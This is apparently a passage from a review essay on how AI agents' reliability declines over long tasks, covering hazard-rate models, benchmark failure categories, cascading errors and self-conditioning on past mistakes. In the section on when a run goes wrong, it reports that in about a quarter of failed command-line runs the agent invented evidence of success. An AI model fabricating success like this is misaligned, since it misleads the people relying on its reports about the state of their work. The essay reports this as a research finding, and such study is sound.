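The probability that a run fails at a given step, if it has not failed before, is its hazard rate. Wang, Wen and colleagues write the hazard at step *t* as λ<sub>*t*</sub>, which gives the probability of surviving *N* steps as

*S<sub>N</sub>* = (1 − λ<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − λ<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − λ<sub>*N*</sub>)

This holds whether or not errors are independent, because each hazard is conditional on the run having survived so far. If the hazard is the same at every step, the product is again *p<sup>N</sup>*, with *p* = 1 − λ.

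Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>

Here *T* is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, because the agent has to succeed at both halves. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

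If we measure hazard by the minute, we don't have to decide what counts as a step. A one-hour task carries the same risk whether we describe it as six ten-minute pieces or sixty one-minute pieces.

The model also predicts how much the time horizon shrinks when the required success rate is higher than 50%. Three consecutive stretches of work, each with an 80% chance of success, have a combined chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%, so the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (more precisely, ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Multiplying 59 minutes by the predicted ratio gives 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough to 15 given the noise in the estimates.

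An agent's horizon shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of 59 minutes would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

Ord read the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The second inference is weak because, in the three-state model, an agent that repairs most of its mistakes also settles into a nearly constant hazard, though a lower one. We therefore cannot tell from the shape of the curve alone whether an agent makes few mistakes or repairs many.

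People succeeded at long tasks more often than they would have with a constant hazard. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate at twelve hours, or eight half-lives, would have been about 0.4%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that they might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different ability.

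### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Ord has since changed his mind about agents. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepts a new analysis of METR's data that allows the hazard to change with task length. It uses the Weibull curve,

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/τ)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where τ sets the time scale and *k* the shape. A value of *k* = 1 gives Ord's original model. The hazard falls over time if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above it. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

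A constant hazard and *k* = 0.6 give considerably different predictions away from the 50% mark. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour, a constant hazard predicts a 25% chance of success on two-hour tasks, while *k* = 0.6 predicts 35%. On short tasks, however, *k* = 0.6 predicts a lower success rate, and the 99% horizon shrinks from 52 seconds to about three.

The three-second estimate deserves little weight. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, according to Ord, but its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. There is too little data on very high success rates to choose between the two curves. In their survey, Chen and colleagues leave open the broader question of whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

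A more basic problem is that the hazard can appear to fall even when no run becomes safer as it goes on. Suppose the agent never makes a mistake on half of all tasks, the easy ones (*p* = 1), and has a step accuracy of 98% on the other half, the hard ones. The average step accuracy is 99%, so the simple formula predicts 37% success at 100 steps. But the agent completes all the easy tasks and 0.98<sup>100</sup> = 13% of the hard ones, so its overall success rate is 57%.

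At the first step, 1% of all runs fail. By the hundredth, most of the hard runs have failed and the remaining runs are mainly easy ones, so only about 0.24% of them fail at that step. The average hazard has dropped by three quarters, even though the hazard within each task is constant. The agent's success rate never falls below 50%, however long the task, so it would have no 50% time horizon.

Short tasks would give almost no warning of this. At ten steps, the mixture produces 90.9% success and the simple formula 90.4%.

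Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 could come from tasks in which the hazard falls, stays constant or even rises, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. The same is true of a log-logistic curve that declines gently enough. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because even a perfectly measured curve would fit all of them.

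Tasks that take people the same time still seem to differ considerably in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that repeated runs of the same model on the same METR task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If human time captured everything that mattered and the runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. Runs launched together might also agree because they share a technical fault. Zhao tested for this and found no clear sign of it, but the test could easily have missed it.

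Repeated runs can also separate the explanations. If step accuracy within a task is constant at *a*, an agent completes *N* steps with probability *a<sup>N</sup>*, and does so twice in a row with probability *a*<sup>2*N*</sup>, which is also its chance of completing 2*N* steps once. The two probabilities are still equal when averaged over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at both lengths. In the example above, the agent succeeds twice in a row on a 50-step task 57% of the time, as often as it succeeds once on a 100-step task. If the chance of failure per step fell during a task, the single long run would succeed more often, because the agent would be less likely to fail in its second half than in a new run of *N* steps.

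Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. In the main analysis of the newer data, nine of the ten strongest models showed signs of a rising hazard. But none of the ten did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with people, not those with estimated times. The data therefore do not establish either a falling or a rising hazard.

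### Whether a step is equally hard in a longer task

All these comparisons assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't be used to check this, since every task has only one length. Zhao therefore built tasks in two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, with identical opening steps. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply the current number by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other.

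Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version but in only 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the long one, although those steps involved the same calculations on the same numbers. That drop is what you would get if the error rate per step rose from about 0.6% to 1.4%. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

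List length accounted for the largest part of the effect in both models, even though the longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt. The models worked through each task in a single reply and used no tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for agents. But the result shows that *p* can depend on *N*, which is harder for the formula to handle than dependence between errors. From Qwen3-8B's results on the short version, the formula would predict 0.87 × 0.87 = 76% success over all 48 steps. In the long version, the model's success rate had already fallen below 76% by step 24.

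## How the kinds of failure change as tasks get longer

Success rates show how often agents fail at long tasks, but not what goes wrong. A longer task may give an agent more chances to make the mistakes it already makes on short ones. It may also allow mistakes that can't happen on a short task, such as forgetting an instruction from 80 steps earlier.

The mix of failures can help show whether longer tasks fail more often only because they have more steps. If an agent has a 1% chance at every step of ruining the task with a bad plan and a 0.5% chance of ruining it by misreading an instruction, about 14% of runs fail within ten steps and 78% within 100, but bad plans cause two thirds of the failures at both lengths. If their share grew with length, either bad plans became more likely as a run went on or the longer tasks were harder to plan from the start.

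### Lengthening the same tasks

HORIZON, the benchmark that Wang, Bai and colleagues built on their measures H\* and *s*, is the most direct attempt to study how failures change as tasks get longer. They lengthened short tasks in four domains. They joined independent tasks together on websites and with a simulated pair of robot arms that moved coloured cubes, and inserted extra steps into command-line and database tasks.

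The starting tasks for the websites and the command line were all ones that GPT-5-mini had completed in a trial run, so an impossible starting task could not explain the later failures. Together, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025, succeeded in 36.3% of 3,132 runs.

Success dropped sharply in every domain, but at different task lengths. It collapsed after very few extensions on websites and fell steeply almost at once with the robot arms. It fell later on command-line and database tasks. The gap between the two models also narrowed once both were doing badly. Wang, Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that better models alone won't solve the problem, but the evidence is weak because two scores near zero can't be far apart.

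As the robot tasks grew over four lengths, GPT-5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4%, and Claude's fell from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. All eight percentages are multiples of 1/27, which suggests only 27 attempts at each length, but the drop is too large to be noise. It is also larger than *p<sup>N</sup>* would predict. Even if each task at the second length had combined five of the original tasks, a constant 92.6% per task would have given GPT-5 a success rate of 68%.

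However, the robot agent wrote its whole plan at once from the positions of the cubes, and a simulator then carried it out. The agent could not see that a cube had slipped and try again. The test therefore measures how well a model can write a long plan, which is only part of what an agent needs on a long task.

### Seven kinds of failure

Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories to find out why runs failed. They regard four as common to both short and long tasks, and three as rare in short ones.

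| Category | Example | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked | Short and long tasks |
| Instruction | Told to change file permissions "except those of mine", the agent changes them all | Short and long tasks |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table has a column for the creation date | Short and long tasks |
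| Planning error | During a migration, the agent deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data | Short and long tasks |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new products, then adds a refurbished one to the cart many pages later | Mainly long tasks |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it | Mainly long tasks |
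| Memory limitation | While scrolling through a list of contributors, the agent loses the earlier entries because they no longer fit in its context window | Mainly long tasks |

Forgetting and memory limitation differ in whether the information is still in the prompt. In the shopping example, the model could still read the instruction but did not act on it. In the contributors example, the harness had already dropped the entries from the prompt.

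Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs, and their agreement was κ = 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement on 30% of runs, this kappa means the experts chose the same label for about 73%. A language model labelled the full set of failures, and its agreement with one human annotator on a set of 40 was 0.84.

The higher figure means that the model closely followed one expert's reading of the categories, which another expert might not share, so it does not show that the model is a better judge than the experts. Forty runs are also too few to check how well the model recognises the rarer failures.

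### Do planning and memory failures take over?

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Supporting that claim would require the share of failures in each category at each task length, but the paper and its appendices break the 1,995 failures down by domain and by model, not by length.

Planning errors were the most common failure overall, making up 36.7% of failures on the command line, 74.9% on websites, 79.3% in databases and 94.9% with the robot arms. The robot-arm figure is unsurprising because that agent's entire output was a plan. Wang, Bai and colleagues list planning errors among the failures that also occur in short tasks.

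The case for memory is weaker because the reported figures conflict. The main text attributes 27.5% of failures to a group that combines memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions. In the appendix, this group accounts for 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 6.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's. No average of those two can reach 27.5%, and the average weighted by the number of failed runs is about 15%. One caption in the appendix also names two older models, although the run counts match the newer ones.

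In the appendix, memory limitation accounts for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. On the command line, Claude failed mostly because it mishandled what the environment returned (44.3%) or misread the instructions (23.4%). Someone who studied only Claude's runs would not call memory a dominant problem.

The rarest category was history error accumulation, which appeared only on the command line, where it made up 0.1% of failures, or about one run. This is surprisingly low, since a small early mistake can ruin all the later work that depends on it.

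### Wrong results carried forward

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, found that errors carried forward were the largest class. They turned public data-analysis notebooks into 68 long conversations averaging about 33 requests each. The agent answers each request by writing code in a notebook that keeps its earlier variables and results. On average, a request depends on material from 11.3 requests earlier.

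An agent can remember every number in a long conversation and still use the wrong version. In one 36-request conversation about Netflix's markets, the eighteenth request changes the cut-off for a long film for that answer only, and the agent must then return to the old value. At the twenty-fourth, it must use the current top markets but with the scores they had before an earlier penalty.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models, answered 48.45% of requests correctly, followed by GPT-5.4 at 43.50% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 41.56%. Accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a conversation. Models did best when they set up an analysis and worst when they had to restore an earlier version, which can only happen later in a conversation, once an earlier version exists. The drop is therefore due both to length and to harder requests.

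Xu and colleagues then classified the wrong answers. Between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) were errors specific to long interactions, which they divided into three types:

- In a cascade error, the agent handles the current request correctly but relies on a wrong earlier result.
- In a state management error, it selects, updates or restores the wrong version of the analysis.
- In a context memory error, it fails to recall or use relevant information from earlier on.

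Cascade errors were the most common kind, ahead of context memory errors, so failing to find old information was not the models' main problem.

HORIZON and LongDS-Bench count errors differently, which is why their findings on errors carried forward seem to conflict. HORIZON's figures give each failed run one label, while LongDS-Bench labels every wrong answer. In the Lisbon trip, the agent noted the wrong date at step 3, which spoiled steps 4 to 11. HORIZON would count one failure and probably label it by whatever caused the misreading. If each step were an answer in LongDS-Bench, there would be one original error and eight cascade errors, making cascades 89% of the total. A large share of cascade errors therefore means that original mistakes spoil many later answers, but agents may still make few of them.

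The agents also took fewer steps per request as the conversation went on, with an average drop of 4.3 from the early to the late stages. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents increasingly relied on existing results and checked less. To test how much harm those results caused, the researchers wiped the notebook's variables once during a conversation but left the conversation intact. Accuracy on the remaining requests rose slightly where the agent had been doing badly or moderately well, and fell substantially where it had been doing well.

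This fits the idea that a fresh start removes bad results as well as good ones. But some of the pattern would have appeared even if the wipe had done nothing, because Xu and colleagues grouped the tasks by their accuracy in the run without a wipe, and an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a better one.

### When a run goes wrong

An early mistake has more time to spread. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, using seven models from 2025 in three harnesses. A model drafted the labels, and two people checked each of the 1,184 failed runs and identified the decisive error, the one that determined the outcome.

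The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. By about step 12, half the runs had passed the point after which the agent made no successful repair. The first visible sign of trouble typically appeared at about step 16.

In one run, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent therefore assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. It found out at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository and got an error that there wasn't one.

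*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) looks for the decisive step in a failed run by restarting the agent from different points and estimating its chance of success from each. This avoids relying on people's judgment in hindsight, which may be inclined to blame the earliest cause. In 47 coding runs with a median of 75 steps, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through, close to the result that Zhao, Li and colleagues reached by reading the runs.

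A mistake early in the run can still come late in the task, however. An agent might make its fatal mistake at step 7 of a ten-step task and then spend 20 more steps on useless repairs. That mistake comes about a quarter of the way through the run but 70% of the way through the task. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied, the agent mainly tried to fix the wrong problem after recovery had become impossible, with a median of 21 steps still to go.

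Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found a difference of around 20 steps for two coding agents and 49 for a third. Floundering may explain this, but hard tasks could also produce the pattern by causing both long runs and failures. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) checked this in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. When they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer. Agents that gathered information before editing and tested their changes did better, and both take extra steps. This doesn't prove that extra steps cause success, because better models may also happen to be more thorough, but it is evidence against treating a long run as a sign of failure.

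Most of the decisive errors could have happened in a short task. Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute 30.7% to a false premise, such as the belief that an unseen command had worked, 24.0% to missing knowledge, and 14.9% to neglect of a stated requirement. The agent may have forgotten some of these requirements, but it ignored others from the start.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent also made at least one mistake and recovered from it. Before the point of no return, agents responded to an error signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. This comparison is a little unfair because agents in failed runs often had very little time to respond, with a median gap of one step between the decisive error and the point of no return. In 26% of failed runs, the agent invented evidence of success, usually at or after the point of no return.

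### Long tasks made of manageable parts

Another way to isolate the effect of length is to build a long task from parts that a model should be able to handle. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to discover hidden rules through experiments. In one of the three environments, the agent walks around a grid of letters and must work out how each letter affects its score or energy. The other two involve rules for transforming strings of letters and the genetics of an imaginary species. Standard runs took more than 60 tool calls on average, and the heaviest took more than 400. All five models, the newest from 2025, scored below human participants.

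To separate length from difficulty, Luo and colleagues varied the number of letters in the grid from one to five and set no limit on how long the agent could explore. They ran this test with one model, GLM-4.5. The percentage of hidden rules it identified fell from 34.4 to 5.62. They conclude that length, rather than the difficulty of each rule, may be the main bottleneck.

The numbers can be interpreted differently. Multiplying the score by the number of hidden rules gives the average number of rules the agent found.

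| Hidden rules | Score (%) | Rules found per run | Tool calls per run | Tool calls per hidden rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | 0.34 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 0.28 | 70 | 35 |
| 3 | 9.37 | 0.28 | 84 | 28 |
| 4 | 7.03 | 0.28 | 87 | 22 |
| 5 | 5.62 | 0.28 | 88 | 18 |

When the number of rules rose from two to five, the agent still found the same number, so its score fell only because there were more to find. It also made far fewer tool calls per rule. It may have lost track of its findings, or it may equally have stopped too soon. The agent could study each letter largely separately, so the extra letters added more to the amount of work than to the dependence between steps.

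Forcing the agent to continue did not help much either. GLM-4.5's score on the grid peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. Luo and colleagues take such declines as evidence that the agent becomes overwhelmed. But each rule is worth 20 points and each setting had 32 runs, so this drop amounts to about one rule across all 32 runs.

They describe eight types of error in the trajectories, including repetitive loops, premature conclusions and experiments that change several things at once. They trace these to gaps in the model's abilities and to "in-context locking", in which an agent sticks to its first assumptions or habits. As statistical support, they show that GLM-4.5's choice of each next token became more predictable as a run went on. Locking onto a bad idea would have this effect, but so would learning something or repeatedly filling in the same format.

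*LongCoT* tests models without tools or an outside environment. Its 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic have short questions, but each takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of interdependent reasoning to solve. Leading models can handle each step on its own, but when the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%.

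Websites and faulty tools can't have caused these failures, so the benchmark shows that long reasoning is hard even without an environment. Occasional errors on steps the models can usually do could explain the low scores, even if the models don't lack a separate ability needed for long problems. If a problem had 100 steps, a model that got each step right 97.7% of the time, failing about one in 43, would score 9.8%.

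### Which failures need a long task?

False premises, misread instructions, missing knowledge and bad plans can all occur in an agent's first few steps, so they affect short tasks too. A long task has more steps at which they can occur, and their rate per step may also rise with length, as the robot results suggest for planning.

Three other failures depend on what has happened earlier. An agent can overlook an old instruction only after a good deal of newer text has accumulated, lose information from its context window only after the window fills, and restore the wrong version of an analysis only after several versions exist. Errors carried forward depend partly on the length of the task. The original mistake may be ordinary, but a long task has more later steps for it to ruin.

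How much each kind of failure contributes today is uncertain. The newest models tested in HORIZON, LongDS-Bench, UltraHorizon, LongCoT and *Failure as a Process* date from the first half of 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2. Each kind's share of failures already differed widely between models of the same generation, as the memory failures in HORIZON show, so these shares may not hold for newer models.

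Experiments that keep the task the same and change only what precedes it give the clearest evidence that length itself contributes to failure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes web agents that completed 40% to 50% of tasks with a short history. When the same tasks came within a longer history, success could fall below 10%, even though the necessary information was still in the context window. The agents mostly failed by losing track of the goal or repeating useless actions. The tasks required no more steps than before, so extra steps can't explain the drop.

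## How earlier mistakes in the record cause new ones

An agent rereads its history at every step, including its mistakes. Its step accuracy could therefore fall during a run because the prompt gets longer or because it contains more errors. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these causes. They found evidence of both and named the effect of past errors self-conditioning.

### A task with nothing to plan

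Each model received a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. Each message supplies the word to look up and the prompt contains the dictionary, so the task requires no planning or outside knowledge. In the main test, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

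All but the two smallest of the seven open models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right so far. The models' accuracy per turn declined as the turns went on, although a constant accuracy of about 95.5% would also bring that chance down to about 50% by turn 15.

Models that only had to look up words, or only had to add two numbers, stayed almost perfect over long runs. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined. Most of the difficulty therefore came from updating the total while doing something else.

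One wrong total makes the later totals wrong too, so Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately. Suppose the true total is 57, the model has written 60, and the next word is worth 10. A reply of 70 counts as correct because the model added 10 to its previous answer. A fall in this score means the model is making new mistakes rather than just carrying an old one forward.

### Rewriting the history

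To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Sinha and colleagues first compared accuracy at turn 1 and turn 100 with a history in which every past answer was correct. Accuracy fell, and they attribute the drop to length because there were no past mistakes to explain it. They then kept the turn fixed at 100 and raised the share of wrong answers in the history. Accuracy fell further, and since the history stayed about as long, the errors in it must have caused the further drop.

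Larger models were much less affected by length. With a fully correct history, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so they were still subject to self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is how language models learn. They are trained largely to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a record full of wrong sums, that may be another wrong sum. The same tendency helps a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at learning from examples this way, which could explain why earlier errors affect them too. The experiment shows that errors in the history lower accuracy, but it doesn't test this explanation.

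### Does reasoning first solve the problem?

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reason at length before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get answers right rather than to continue the pattern in their context. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have approached each turn more independently. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer to earlier answers.

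The result is encouraging, but this task makes it unusually easy to start afresh. The prompt still contains every word the model has received, so the model can ignore its past answers and work out the total again. An agent that has booked two flights, however, has to take them into account when it chooses a hotel.

Other remedies worked less well or had a narrower use:

- Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step, with the reasoning from earlier turns left in the prompt, still did worse when the history contained errors.
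- Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first. But the checks used up the context window, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.
- Removing old history helped Gemma 3 12B keep going for longer, and the fewer recent turns it could see, the better it did. This also shortened the prompt, so the gain can't be credited to the missing errors alone.

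Removing old turns works here because the model needs only the latest total. In the Lisbon trip, however, an agent given only the last three steps would have lost the rule about refundable fares before it booked the first flight.

Later work found that reasoning models can copy mistakes too. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a failed solution to a problem in the prompt, told the model to check it and asked for a new solution. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model, from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems, from 88.8% to 88.1%. It fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on 13 problems from the 2025 competition, though that is a small sample for judging a six-point drop.

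Telling models that the earlier solution was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the new solutions also resembled the failed ones in structure. The running-sum result may differ because Sinha and colleagues' thinking models saw only wrong totals, while the models in *Contextual Drag* saw an incorrect worked solution to the problem they had to solve, which gave them much more to copy.

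A model can also repeat a wrong answer when the user asks the same question again without correcting it. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in the model's earlier turns and found that performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, in tests that included Claude Sonnet 4.6. In smaller models, performance fell further as the number of repeated wrong answers rose from one to five. But a model that treats its previous answer as reliable has a reason to repeat it, so this test measures failure to revise an answer more than a tendency to make new mistakes.

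### How far models got in one reply

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and asked for the sum in a single reply. They measured how many words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried could not handle more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

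These figures are from 2025 and do not describe current models. The task was also addition, which a model could in principle learn to do without working through the words in order, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The researchers therefore repeated the test with matrix multiplication, where order matters, and again found that reasoning greatly increased the number of steps.

### A wrong number that stays wrong

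A past mistake can also do lasting damage without making new mistakes more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with reasoning switched off. In each reply, the model gave the number of records processed so far and details of the current record, such as the sum of two numbers. The count only had to go up by one each time, and the model made no counting errors in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps in total.

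In a follow-up, Serval changed the count in the model's latest answer at about step 100 to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

After the change, the model kept adding one correctly, so those turns would count as correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, even though the result looks like self-conditioning. Serval's planted number is like the wrong date in the Lisbon trip, where the agent handled each later step sensibly. A real run can suffer from both a carried-forward error and self-conditioning. Correcting the current number may fix only the first, because the older wrong entries would still be in the prompt, where they could encourage new mistakes.

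The count also failed when the history started without mistakes. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message, the count failed in all 20 runs, though the model's error rate on the current record did not noticeably rise. A list of codes the model had already seen also broke the count in all 20 runs, even though the list was relevant to another part of the job. An agent's harness adds text in a similar way when it inserts search results or saved notes, so a rising error rate late in a run does not prove self-conditioning.

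Serval then tested whether reminders could protect the count from the irrelevant text, using 20 runs of 200 steps for each condition.

| Text added to the irrelevant block | Runs with a counting error |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
| The correct count, before every message | 0 of 20 |

A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the right count, and only four regained it and kept it to the end. The experimenter supplied the correct count, but a working agent would need its own trustworthy source, such as a program that counts the records. The test also used one small model and a very simple counter, so it doesn't show how often a stronger agent would need reminding.

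### Conversations that take a wrong turn

In conversation, a model's first mistake is often a guess. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later explains that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60 and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

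Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the model received an instruction piece by piece than when it received the whole instruction at once. When the pieces came together in one list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. When the pieces came separately, the models tended to propose full answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers after the missing facts arrived. Their best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

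The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. This is another reason not to conclude from the running-sum test that reasoning prevents a model's own earlier mistakes from affecting it.

Laban and colleagues also tried repeating all the pieces in one last message. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the full list at the start, but 76.6% when the list came at the end of a piecemeal conversation. The model had the same information both times, so the earlier conversation must have caused the 14-point difference. That conversation included the user's partial requests and any correct statements by the model as well as its wrong guesses, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop the guesses caused.

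In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than unreliable models. This may explain the early guesses, but it is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o's lower score after the full list, because by then the user had stated every requirement.

A model's past replies may often be unnecessary in ordinary conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that replacing them with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often preserved answer quality with about an eighth of the text. But over a third of the users' messages in these conversations made sense on their own, while the steps of a long task depend much more on what came before.

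### Does the same thing happen in agents' work?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe a test that would show whether something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. Researchers freeze a run partway through, including its files and the rest of its environment, change only the history that the model reads, and let the same agent continue. Someone who labels a finished trajectory can see that a mistake came before a failure, but not whether the run would have succeeded without it.

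Sinha and colleagues' rewritten histories follow this logic, although their task has no outside environment to freeze. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, also follows it. It presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims seemed to come from somewhere else. This tendency could make an agent's own mistakes especially persistent, but the experiment used single claims in mathematics and logic problems.

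Most of the evidence from agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues searched a set of annotated failures for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, were similar to self-conditioning. The figures were 33% for WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% for GAIA. They acknowledge that the correctness of a step in such tasks is often a matter of opinion. An agent that doesn't know where to find an object may also keep searching the same places whether or not its failed attempts remain in the prompt.

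Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, avoided these judgments by counting tool calls. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models tried 108 realistic tasks three times each. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs and treated all other tools as off the path. When a model succeeded in some attempts at a task and failed in others, one off-path call raised the chance of the next call being off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%.

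In one example, a model tried twice to create a GitHub milestone, a kind of project deadline. Both runs began with the same five calls. One finished at the sixth step, while the other fetched a web page instead, then made 32 more off-path calls and never wrote the required file.

Lee describes this as a causal mechanism. Comparing runs by the same model on the same task rules out differences in model ability and task difficulty. But Lee didn't make any agent take a wrong turn, and acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could affect both its choice of tools and its success. Agents also tend to use tools in bursts. An agent that opens a web page may well make several browser calls in a row, even when the page is a sensible detour. The 22.7-point figure therefore shows that off-path calls cluster, without showing that one causes the next.

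Lee also found that successful and failed runs used similar tools until about three quarters of the way through, and concluded that agents drift off course gradually. This seems to conflict with the early decisive errors that Zhao, Li and colleagues found in command-line work. But Lee's measure records only tool names, so it would miss an early call that used the right tool with the wrong date.

If drift does cause failure, a restart might help. Lee estimates that restarting, at the three-quarter mark, the third of runs that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee didn't test this estimate, which assumes that the restarted runs would keep to the usual tools as closely as successful runs do.

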